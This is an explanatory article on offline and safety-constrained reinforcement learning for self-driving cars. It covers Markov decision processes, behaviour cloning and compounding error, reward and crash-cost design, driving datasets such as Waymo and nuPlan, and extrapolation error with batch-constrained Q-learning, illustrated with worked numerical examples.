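# Safe exploration and safety-constrained offline reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

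## Why cars are trained on recorded driving

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. In autonomous driving, it improves a policy, which is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. In its basic form, reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and on a road an error can be a crash. Two lines of research try to reduce this risk. Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy on a fixed set of recorded driving, so no car moves while the policy learns. Safe exploration lets a real or simulated vehicle try new actions but limits the number or severity of safety violations.

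In an ordinary driving scene, a self-driving car (researchers call it the ego vehicle) follows a slow car on a road with two lanes in the same direction. Both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 30 metres apart. The ego vehicle's target speed is 25 metres per second, and the left lane looks empty. It can stay in its lane or move into the left one.

### From cameras to the steering wheel

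Engineers traditionally split a driving system into four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a description of the scene, such as the position and speed of a car 30 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Motion planning picks a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, such as following the car ahead or moving left and accelerating. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

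Learned policies differ in how much of this chain they replace. The policy in *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) comes in after perception. It receives a list containing the ego vehicle's own motion, the 15 nearest road users, nearby lane points and the route, and it outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025), from Toyota, describes an "end-to-end" policy that takes in camera images along with readings such as the car's own speed. It picks a short future trajectory from a fixed set, which a controller then has to follow. This difference affects how a crash can be explained, because a policy that hits the slow car despite receiving an accurate object list has made a bad decision, while an end-to-end policy may never have detected the car.

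### What pulling out is worth

Reinforcement learning needs the scene in a particular mathematical form, the Markov decision process. It has five main ingredients:

- the state s, everything relevant about the present moment (speeds, gaps, lanes);
- the action a, here "follow" or "pull out";
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward r, a number for how good the current step was;
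- the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Driving fits this roughly at best, since no camera shows what the driver ahead intends. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial on the subject, also describes a partially observed version, where the policy gets observations instead of the full state. In either version, the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

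Most of the methods for doing this train a second network next to the policy, the critic. It estimates Q(s, a): the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The Bellman equation ties each such value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of Q(s′, a′))

where a′ is whatever the policy does next. With the best available action in place of a′, the same equation describes the optimal policy.

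Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let one step last a second, let γ be 0.9, and let the reward be the car's speed divided by its target speed. Following then earns 15/25 = 0.6 per second, and following forever is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + …, which adds up to 6. Now pull out. The first second earns 0.5, because the car still does 15 and the designer takes off 0.1 for the sideways lurch. After that second there is a 95% chance that the lane really was free, a state that the critic currently values at 9. There is a 5% chance that a faster car has come up from behind and the ego vehicle has to brake and drop back, which the critic values at 5. So:

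Q(following, pull out) = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 8.42

Pulling out has a value of 8.42, compared with 6 for following. Calculating the 8.42 is one Bellman backup. If the critic's earlier estimate for pulling out was 7, training moves it slightly towards 8.42. Training does the same for millions of other states and actions, while the policy shifts towards actions the critic rates highly.

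In practice nobody knows the 95% figure. The learner has recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the one next state that followed. A transition in which the lane was free gives a target of 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, and one with the faster car gives 5.0. Averaged in the right proportion, these targets come to 8.42 again. But if fast cars from behind are rarer in the logs than on the road, the estimate is too high, and the error can't be detected from the calculation.

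### Copying the driver

The simplest way to learn from a driving log is to imitate the driver. In behaviour cloning, the network receives a recorded scene, and training reduces the difference between its output and what the human did. This requires no reward or critic. According to Noguchi and Yamamoto, most end-to-end driving models rely on this sort of imitation.

Small errors can build up when a network trained to copy human drivers controls the car. Suppose it steers slightly too far left and ends up 20 centimetres off the centre of the lane. The human drivers were seldom there, so the network has few examples to go on, its next output is a little worse, and the car drifts further. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the usual name for this problem, covariate shift, which means that the situations the policy meets in use differ from those in its training data.

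*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of how a cloned policy's errors compound. If errors didn't affect later steps, a policy that errs with probability ε per step in states the expert visits would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. The bound for a cloned policy is T²ε, because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. Guillen-Perez's recordings last nine seconds at ten steps a second, so T is about 90. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.09 if errors don't affect later steps and up to 8.1 if they do. Some problems reach this bound, but the theorem doesn't establish whether motorway driving is one of them.

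Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. The learner drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on the enlarged dataset. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a 20-centimetre drift, u is small, since a competent driver corrects it within a second. For pulling out in front of a fast car, u may be very large, and the bound's linear growth is then no longer useful. DAgger also needs an expert available during training, which, as Guillen-Perez points out, a fixed dataset cannot provide.

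The quadratic bound assumes that the learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for chess moves but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error can in the worst case grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances naturally die away. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings but need different corrections once the learner strays, so whichever correction the learner adopts destabilises one of them. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies. In the team's simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates varied actions, did better than plain cloning, and better still when it committed to several actions at a time. Sufficiently spread-out data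 also avoids the problem, which is a reasonable argument for including some drifting and recovering in driving logs.

The driving experiments agree qualitatively with these theorems, though none of the theorems is about traffic. Guillen-Perez trained three increasingly sophisticated networks to imitate the same driving data. The best one reached a low imitation error but still failed in longer simulated drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in an open-source driving simulator, calls low error on held-out recordings necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Noguchi and Yamamoto describe a separate weakness called causal confusion, in which a network may learn to brake in response to the brake lights of the car ahead and miss the obstacle that made both drivers brake.

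### Trying things out, or guessing from the log

Online reinforcement learning deals with the drift directly, because the policy drives during training and learns from the awkward situations it gets itself into. However, it has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. A learner with no prior knowledge would probably have to pull out in front of a fast car more than once to learn not to do it.

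Levine and colleagues mention a car that learned to follow its lane by reinforcement learning on a real road, with a human intervening when it broke a safety constraint. It is more common to train in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. But Noguchi and Yamamoto give the computation needed for photorealistic rendering with large networks as a main reason for avoiding online training, because each change to the reward requires another compute-intensive run.

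Offline reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the critic but learns from a fixed dataset, recorded by a human or machine behaviour policy, instead of from its own driving. Unlike cloning, it can make use of bad driving, because a low reward marks a recorded collision as something to avoid. Noguchi and Yamamoto deliberately included noisy drivers and a random one in their simulated dataset. Offline reinforcement learning can also combine parts of different recordings. If one log shows a car dropping back to open a gap and another shows a car passing from such a gap, a good offline method can learn the whole manoeuvre even though no driver in the data performed it.

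An offline learner cannot test its guesses. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as one of answering "what if" questions. If the log shows only drivers who stayed behind a slow car, the critic's estimate of the value of pulling out is an extrapolation. An online learner would correct an inflated estimate by trying the move, but an offline learner keeps it. Because the offline learner favors actions with high estimates, it tends to choose the ones whose estimates are inflated. This problem, called extrapolation error, is the main technical obstacle in the field. And if good overtakes are missing from the data, no amount of training will find them.

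Offline reinforcement learning does not escape compounding error in theory either. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid quadratic growth in error. The exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to offline reinforcement learning when all the data come from the expert. The case for preferring it to cloning is therefore empirical. Guillen-Perez reports that a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning had a collision rate 7.4 times lower than the best cloned policy, with the same recordings and network design. This result comes from one researcher and one simulator.

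In 2020, Levine and colleagues considered offline reinforcement learning promising for cars because exploration could endanger passengers, but noted that it was not yet used significantly in real self-driving vehicles. They expected successful driving methods to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Noguchi and Yamamoto's method does this by maximising the critic's value while pulling the policy towards an expert-like trajectory. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that most fine-tuning after the initial behaviour cloning still uses recorded states.

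### Safe on average, or safe at every moment

So far a crash is just a low reward, so the car's safety depends on the size of the penalty, which is hard to set. In the slow-car example, suppose, again with invented figures, that overtaking carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision and following carries a 1-in-100,000 chance. Overtaking gains 2.42 in reward and adds 0.00099 in risk, so the break-even penalty for a crash is about 2,444. With a penalty of 2,000 the car always overtakes, and with 3,000 it never does. The designer cannot tell from either penalty what crash rate is acceptable.

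A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer state the crash rate directly. It adds a cost, a second signal separate from the reward that counts unsafe events, and asks for the policy that

maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the form in which researchers often model the whole problem. Set the cost of a collision to 1 and d to one in 10,000 per encounter with a slow car. If the policy has only this one state to go on, the best solution is a loaded coin: overtake in one encounter out of eleven and follow in the other ten. The average risk then comes to exactly one in 10,000. Each of those overtakes, however, is as dangerous as before, and ten patient encounters have paid for it.

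*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that constraints on averages are unsuitable for avoiding collisions. A state-wise constraint must hold on every transition. A rule such as "never change lanes with a car less than two seconds behind in the new lane" permits overtaking when the gap exists and forbids it when it doesn't, regardless of how safely the car has driven so far. Usage varies a little. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) limits the expected cost at each step, which is stricter than limiting the average over the trip but still allows violations by chance. A per-step rule can also be written as a limit on a total. *FISAR* (2020) explains how to do this by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 otherwise, then summing the costs without discounting over a drive of fixed length. Setting the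 limit on this total, d, to zero forbids every violation, while any higher limit allows some chance of one.

A separate question is when the limit has to hold. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose finished policy is meant to be safe from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe too. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| Family | While the policy learns | Once the policy is finished |
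|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Safe, because the learner does not drive | No explicit limit |
| Online reinforcement learning, reward only | Unsafe outside a simulator | Crash penalties in the reward, no limit |
| Offline reinforcement learning, reward only | Safe, because the learner does not drive | Crash penalties in the reward, no limit |
| Constrained learning with an adjustable penalty on cost | Unsafe if online, safe if offline | Usually an average limit |
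| Methods that confine the policy to a known safe set | State-wise, if their assumptions hold | State-wise, on the same condition |

The methods in the last row rely on assumptions that make them a less obvious choice than they first appear. Some correct any policy that leaves the safe set, and defining that set requires considerable prior knowledge of how the vehicle and its surroundings behave. Others start with a policy already known to be safe and expand the set only as evidence comes in. This approach requires less prior knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues judge that it explores even more conservatively.

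Offline learning is safe during training because the policy learns from recordings and doesn't control a car. This doesn't ensure that the finished policy will drive safely, and it could still pull out in front of a lorry on its first day on the road.

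## Defining states, actions, rewards and safety costs

A driving log mostly lists the position, heading and speed of the recording car and of every road user its sensors detected, ten times a second, usually with a map of the lanes. Offline reinforcement learning needs transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward, the next state and a flag for whether the drive ended there. Constrained methods also need a cost. Researchers can take the states more or less directly from the log, but they have to calculate the actions and design the reward and the cost.

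The terminal flag, which marks whether a drive has ended, also affects what the critic learns. When it is set, the critic's target is the reward alone, with no future value added. If a nine-second recording stops in the middle of an overtake, the drive hasn't ended, and flagging the last step would teach the critic that whatever follows has zero value. Noguchi and Yamamoto stop their simulated drives when the car crashes, leaves the road or leaves its route, or when the scene runs out, but they don't set the flag in the last case.

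### What the policy gets to see

Guillen-Perez's object list contains 301 numbers. Three give the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw rate (how fast its heading changes). Ten numbers for each of the 15 nearest road users describe its position, velocity, heading, size and type. The rest give nearby lane and crossing points, ten points along the route, and eight facts such as the distance to the goal and the colour of the traffic light. All positions are relative to the ego vehicle, so a slow car 30 metres ahead produces the same numbers wherever the ego vehicle is.

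The policy can't react to anything missing from the state. If the state lists only the 15 nearest road users, a row of parked cars within 40 metres may fill the list and leave out a fast car 60 metres behind in the left lane. If that car is closing at 20 metres per second, it will draw level in three seconds. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) instead uses 120 simulated laser distances around the self-driving car, with a range of 50 metres. The fast car would come into range two and a half seconds before it drew level.

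Guillen-Perez takes the route points from the path the human went on to drive, so the state partly reveals the driver's choice. If the driver stayed behind the slow car, for example, the points continue straight in the right lane. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, defines the route more loosely. It searches the map for every path the car could legally take and accepts those that follow the same road as the recorded drive. Adding these routes to a cloned policy's input cut the share of drives that went off route from 2.3% to 1.0%.

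Camera images show brake lights and indicators, which Guillen-Perez's object list leaves out. But a log only has images taken from the car's actual position, so it has none for a policy that would have driven a metre further left. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes a workaround in which a neural simulator reconstructs the scene and renders it from the shifted position. More input isn't always better. In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine laser scans, lane geometry, nearby vehicles and waypoints, and argue that irrelevant detail in such a large state can mask the few signs of danger.

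### Recovering the driver's actions

The Waymo recordings show where the car went but not what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Researchers work backwards using the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one steerable front wheel and one rear wheel, a distance L apart (the wheelbase). "Kinematic" means that the model covers geometry only and ignores tyre forces and skidding. *RealDrive* (2025) gives this version:

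x′ = x + v cos θ × Δt

y′ = y + v sin θ × Δt

v′ = v + a × Δt

θ′ = θ + (v / L) tan δ × Δt

Here x and y are the position, v the speed, θ the heading, a the acceleration, δ the angle of the front wheels and Δt the time step. Rearranging the last two lines gives the action:

a = (v′ − v) / Δt

δ = arctan(L × (θ′ − θ) / (v × Δt))

Suppose that over 0.1 seconds the logged speed rises from 10.0 to 10.2 metres per second, the heading changes by 0.02 radians, and the wheelbase is 2.8 metres. The acceleration is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 m/s². The car travels about 1.0 metre, so the steering angle is arctan(2.8 × 0.02 / 1.0) = arctan(0.056), or about 3.2 degrees. The driver was speeding up gently through a left-hand bend with a radius of about 50 metres.

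Small errors in the log produce large errors in the action. If one of the two speeds is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the acceleration is calculated as 1 or 3 m/s² instead of 2. Steering errors are worse near a standstill. At 0.1 metres per second, a heading error of 0.001 radians looks like 16 degrees of steering. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) attributes the errors in the data to sensor noise, blocked views and Waymo's own smoothing. Smoothing removes jitter, but it could presumably also make a real emergency stop look gentler. Guillen-Perez clips accelerations to between −10 and 8 m/s² and steering to 0.8 radians either way. He keeps the clipped steps because deleting them would leave gaps in the sequence.

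The bicycle model also has several versions, which give different results. According to *GPUDrive* (2024), another simulator for Waymo's data, the standard version is not fully invertible, which makes it awkward for recovering actions. A simplified version always gives an action but ignores the vehicle's length, so a lorry turns like a small car. It still reproduced recorded paths more closely than the standard version.

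A policy can also output a short trajectory for a controller to follow. *EasyChauffeur* (2024) describes two problems with this in Waymax. In one mode, the simulator places the car at whatever position the policy outputs, even if the car has to teleport or spin on the spot. With the bicycle model switched on, the simulator fits steering and acceleration to the requested points, and the car may drive a different path. A critic that attributes the result to the requested path is then learning about an action the car did not take.

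The choice of states, actions, rewards and safety costs can matter as much as the learning method. Fu and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning with different action representations. Policies that chose from a fixed set of steering and acceleration values collided in 4.6% of drives and left the road in 1.1%. Policies with continuous values collided in 11.2% and left the road in 13.6%, though this off-road rate varied enormously between training runs. The team suggests that a fixed set makes it easier to represent several distinct options, such as following and pulling out.

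### Rewards for a good drive

Most driving rewards are weighted sums. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's, which is typical, the car earns a point for each metre of progress along the route and loses points for facing the wrong way or straying from the lane centre. It gains 10 points for arriving and loses 5 if the drive ends any other way.

Progress is hard to define. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. A reward for the fraction of the route covered scores them equally, but any commuter would prefer the second. The lane-centre term rewards a style of driving instead of a result, so it penalises the car for pulling out even when the car ahead is weaving about. Knox and colleagues found terms of this general kind in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed.

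Comfort terms usually penalise acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and fast turning, but they miss some of what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues mention that passengers can be frightened when a driver brakes later than they would have, even if the stop turns out to be safe.

Time to collision is the usual measure of a near miss. *Driving is a Game* (2025) defines it as the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and heading. If an ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15, the time to collision is three seconds. If the ego vehicle slows to 15 metres per second and follows three metres behind the car, the time to collision is infinite, although it could hardly stop in time if the car braked. The original proposal for the nuPlan benchmark, *NuPlan* (2021), also measures the time gap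 to the car in front, which would be 0.2 seconds in the second case.

Combining the reward terms requires choosing weights for quantities with no common unit. Guillen-Perez gives route-following a weight of 2, safety −5 and comfort −3, then divides the total by 10 and applies a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. The safety term grows with the square of the shortfall when the time to collision with a vehicle ahead drops below 2.5 seconds, and the formula has no separate term for a crash.

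The exact scaling isn't published, so this example assumes that both penalties are plain squares. With a time to collision of half a second, the safety penalty is 5 × 2² = 20. Braking at 6 m/s² adds a comfort penalty of 3 × 6² = 108. Ignoring the route term, the squashed reward for that step is −0.96 without braking and −1.00 with it. Braking can still earn more reward over the following seconds, but not braking scores higher in that step. Guillen-Perez's finished policy avoided most collisions, so his code may well scale the terms differently. Still, conflicts like this may explain why researchers end up adjusting weights until the car drives as intended, as had all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards.

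### A penalty is not a limit

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two crash penalties, a fixed deduction from the reward and one that rises with the speed of impact. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use a cost, separate from the reward, of 2 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road. Some studies use a penalty or a cost depending on the method. In the experiments of *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), a crash subtracts 1 from the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning methods and counts as a cost for constrained methods.

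The difference shows up in a small example. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Safety and Exploration Enhancement*, used this reward in a highway simulation:

r = 0.4 × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − 1 × (collision)

A car at top speed earns 0.4 per step, and a car halfway between the minimum and maximum speeds ("half speed" from here on) earns 0.2. The discount factor is 0.7. Take one policy that drives flat out and crashes at step 5, counting from step 0, which ends the episode. Another drives at half speed for ever and never crashes. Their returns are:

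Flat out: 0.4 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240) − 0.7⁵ × 1 = 1.109 − 0.168 = 0.94

Half speed: 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67

The certain crash scores about 40% better because, by step 5, discounting has reduced the penalty from 1 to 0.168 and has also reduced the value of all the driving the car will miss. This result comes from the formula, not from observing the car that Shi and colleagues trained.

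A larger penalty can make slow driving the better policy, but the penalty needed rises steeply the later the crash comes. For a crash at step 5, the two policies tie at a penalty of 2.63, and slow driving is better above that. The penalty has to exceed 22 if the crash comes at step 10, and 834 if it comes at step 20. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 makes slow driving better than driving flat out and crashing at step 5, by 4.0 to 1.04. Driving flat out is still better if the crash comes at step 16 or later. It can also be better under a large penalty if a crash is unlikely. With the original discount factor and a penalty of 100, it remains the better choice as long as the chance of crashing at step 5 is below 3.9%.

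Suppose a collision is instead a separate cost of 1, and the expected cost is limited to 0.01 per drive. The flat-out policy has a cost of 1, so the limit rules it out, however large the reward for speed. It also rules out the 3.9% gamble. But a cost limit can fail if costs are discounted. Keswani and Bhattacharyya discount costs in the same way as rewards, which is common. At a discount factor of 0.7, a crash at step 10 counts as only 0.028, so a limit of 0.03 would admit a policy that is certain to crash at that step. Adding up the costs without discounting, as *FISAR* does, avoids this.

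Published crash penalties have mostly been far too small. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions they could check, seven gave the crash a higher return. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each function gave a higher return for staying parked. Even the strictest limit was about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. These calculations used no discounting, so the discount factor isn't the only cause.

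Defenders of small penalties usually argue that a learner which still drives badly would otherwise learn that not moving is safest. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Guo and colleagues raise another difficulty, specific to learning from fixed data. They deduct 100 for a collision, and say that such rare, very large values among small everyday rewards can destabilise training. They keep the penalty and change the learning method instead.

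A better argument for penalties is that they never stop rewarding safer driving. A policy subject to a limit gains nothing from going below it, which is why the best policy in the earlier overtaking example used up its whole allowance. A penalty can also be larger for a death than for a scraped bumper. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation set in 2020 as the value of a statistical life. This at least makes the trade-off explicit.

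A limit on safety cost doesn't need resetting when the reward for speed changes. However, constrained learners are often cautious, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that they tend to sacrifice performance to meet their limits. A limit still seems the clearer instruction for rare and severe events, and a designer can also add a penalty for risk below it. Later methods differ mainly in how they enforce the limit.

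### Where the crashes come from

Neither approach works if the data contain no crashes. When every recorded cost is zero, a critic trained to predict cost can learn to output zero, and then every policy appears to meet every limit. A penalty also has no effect, however large it is, because no transition triggers it.

Human logs come close to this. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds about 570 hours of driving. If we assume an average speed of 40 km/h and one crash per 100,000 km, the dataset covers roughly 23,000 km and would contain about a quarter of a crash. *RCG* (2025) uses the field's term for this, the "curse of rarity". It also explains that real crash footage doesn't fill the gap because the collections are small, mostly come from dashcams and surveillance cameras, and tend to have only coarse labels, such as when the crash happened and who was involved. Few have the second-by-second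 positions needed to recover actions.

Automatic crash detection in driving logs produces false positives. When Fu and colleagues replayed recorded human drives in Waymax, 0.6% registered a collision and 0.3% left the road, which they attribute to noise in the logged data and in the boxes drawn around vehicles. At that rate, the 44,000 scenarios in the evaluation set would produce about 270 false collisions. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed human drives, the vehicle left the road in 2% of Waymo scenarios and 1% of nuPlan scenarios, probably for similar reasons.

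The cost of crashing therefore has to come from another source, and the most direct is simulated failure. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* points out that a value function needs examples on both sides of a boundary to locate it, and expert drivers rarely go near the boundary. It describes several remedies. ChauffeurNet pushes the recorded car off its path and synthesises collisions and off-road driving. KING keeps the recorded car's path unchanged and adjusts the other drivers' paths until one of them hits the car. The noisy drivers in Noguchi and Yamamoto's simulated dataset serve the same purpose.

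Generated crashes also distort the critic's risk estimate. Suppose the state omits the fast car behind, as the list of 15 neighbours does, and 30% of the simulated pull-outs end in a collision with it. The critic will learn a risk of about 30%, because nothing in the state separates the safe pull-outs from the unsafe ones. That figure depends on how many crashes the researcher chose to generate and doesn't measure the risk on real roads.

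Near misses are real events and much more common than crashes, but using them means assuming that a short time to collision reliably indicates crash risk. Rules are even easier to apply, because a program can check any path against the road edge, including paths nobody drove. It can also check a path against other cars' recorded positions, though those drivers might have braked or swerved in response. The check has to use the actual scene because, as *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out, a path close to the expert's isn't necessarily safe. For example, a path half a metre to the left of the expert's may be fatal if a cyclist is there, even if it would be safe on an empty road.

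If the dataset includes failures, the learner has to treat them as failures. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) concerns mobile robots, but the same problem arises in driving. The paper distinguishes between transitions in successful runs, which show what to do, and transitions in collision runs, which mainly mark regions to avoid. A learner that treats both alike may become overly cautious or learn the unsafe behaviour.

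### Four sources of driving data

| | Where the driving comes from | Failures available | Main difficulty for learning costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Real traffic in six US cities | Almost none, plus false collisions from noise | Costs must come from near misses, rules or added simulation |
| nuPlan | Real traffic, with a simulator for testing planners | Almost none in the logs; planners can crash in simulation | Replayed cars don't avoid the ego vehicle |
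| MetaDrive | Generated roads and traffic, or imported logs | Collisions, road departures and, in some datasets, speeding | Studies define cost differently |
| CARLA | Artificial towns with simulated cameras and other sensors | Whatever the chosen driving policies produce | No human recordings or real traffic supplied |

Published figures for the size of the Waymo dataset differ, probably because some count the full recordings and others count only extracts. *IGDrivSim* (2024) gives more than 570 hours from 1,750 kilometres of road, while Fu and colleagues give more than 250 hours. The 100,000 recordings come to about 556 hours at their full 20 seconds each, and to about 250 hours if researchers use only the nine-second extracts. Waymo selected the scenes for interactions between road users, so they are busier than average driving, but the people in them still nearly always avoid hitting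 each other.

nuPlan has fewer vehicles per scene and more pedestrians, at least in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's samples: 52 vehicles and 22 pedestrians in Boston, against 85 and 12 in the Waymo data. Its simulator has two modes, as *Shift & Drift* (2026) explains. Other cars either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front and their relative speed. In replay mode, if the ego vehicle slows down more than the human did, the car behind may drive straight into it. A cost that counted every such contact would teach the policy not to brake, which is a good reason for nuPlan to count only at-fault collisions.

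nuPlan's scoring, set out in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers a third way of treating a crash. Time to collision, progress, speed limit and comfort form a weighted average, which the benchmark then multiplies by scores for collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making at least some progress. A serious at-fault crash makes the whole scenario worth zero, and no amount of comfort can buy it back. Averaging over scenarios lets the trade-off in again, however. A planner that scores 0.95 in 98 scenarios and crashes in two averages 0.93, ahead of a careful one that scores 0.90 every time.

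Researchers can generate as many failures as they want in MetaDrive. In the safe exploration tests in *MetaDrive* (2021), the simulator scatters obstacles on the road, adds 1 to the cost for each crash and lets the car drive on. The same paper includes 36,000 transitions from human drivers, but their 97% success rate leaves few failures to learn from. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead used the Intelligent Driver Model to drive the ego vehicle at varying levels of aggressiveness. This produced a wide range of safe and unsafe drives, although the failures come from an aggressive rule-based program rather than a distracted human. Research from 2026, such as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, still uses these datasets, whose nine MetaDrive tasks combine three levels of road difficulty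 with three of traffic density. Their cost counts speeding, collisions and leaving the road, so the total doesn't show which of these occurred.

CARLA provides rendered camera images useful for end-to-end policies, but it comes with no human driving, so researchers have to supply the drivers as well as the traffic. In tests by Guo and colleagues with up to 60 background vehicles, the best policy averaged a reward of 4,296. The 100-point collision penalty is about 2% of that, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the reward the car loses if a crash ends its drive early.

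## Learning from recorded driving without overrating untried actions

Extrapolation error leads the policy to choose overrated actions, and training also passes their inflated values on to actions that are in the log.

### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose a lorry has broken down across the lane ahead. Every driver in the log who met something similar braked, and from those examples the critic has learned, correctly, that braking is worth 5. Nobody swerved. The critic is a neural network, so it produces a value for swerving anyway, based on steering in other situations, and that value is 9. The true value is 1, because there is a barrier beside the lane. (All these figures are invented.)

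Q-learning, a standard way of training a critic, uses this target for each recorded transition:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The transition that ends in front of the lorry has a reward of 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its target should be 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, but swerving now has the highest value in the next state, 9, so the target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7. Training therefore raises the value of an ordinary recorded action, driving up to the lorry. For the transition before that, the target is 8.43 instead of 5.19. The error spreads into well-covered parts of the log, and discounting reduces it slowly, so that 1.4 of the original excess of 4 remains ten steps back.

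This can happen even if the critic is unbiased. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 4, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 7.1, well above the 5 for braking. Noguchi and Yamamoto's policy chooses among 4,096 trajectories, so it has many more chances to pick one whose value is overestimated.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem and measured its severity. They trained DDPG, a standard method that learns a policy and a critic together, on three fixed datasets of about a million steps each from a simulated hopping robot. One dataset was deliberately noisy and varied, one was the experience that a second DDPG learner was collecting and learning from at the same time, and one came from a trained expert. In all three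 cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had collected the data, even when both learned from identical data. With the expert's data, the closest case to a log of competent human driving, it soon began selecting actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to three related causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action, and training may fit the critic mostly to situations that the new policy rarely meets. The recorded outcomes of an action may also not represent its real outcomes. For example, if a fast car comes up from behind in 5% of pull-outs, a log of 20 pull-outs has a 36% chance of containing no such car, and the critic then learns that pulling out carries no such risk. This third cause also affects recorded actions, so avoiding untried actions doesn't remove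 it.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that every target used to train the critic takes its next state from the log, so only the action can be unfamiliar. Once the finished policy drives, however, it can reach states that the log doesn't contain.

### Choosing among familiar actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, limits the actions that the policy can consider. It works in three steps:

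1. Generate: a generative model, trained on the log, proposes several actions that the recorded drivers might have taken in this state.
2. Perturb: a second network shifts each proposal slightly, within a fixed range, to raise its value.
3. Rank: the critic scores the results, and the policy takes the highest.

The policy takes whichever aᵢ + ξᵢ has the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ), where the aᵢ come from the generative model and no adjustment ξᵢ may exceed a limit Φ. The critic's targets use the same restricted choice. In front of the lorry, the model might generate braking at 4, 5 and 6 m/s², and the second network might change the 6 to 6.3. The model never generates a swerve, so the swerve's value of 9 has no effect. BCQ amounts to cloning when the model generates one action and Φ is zero, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with many actions and a large Φ.

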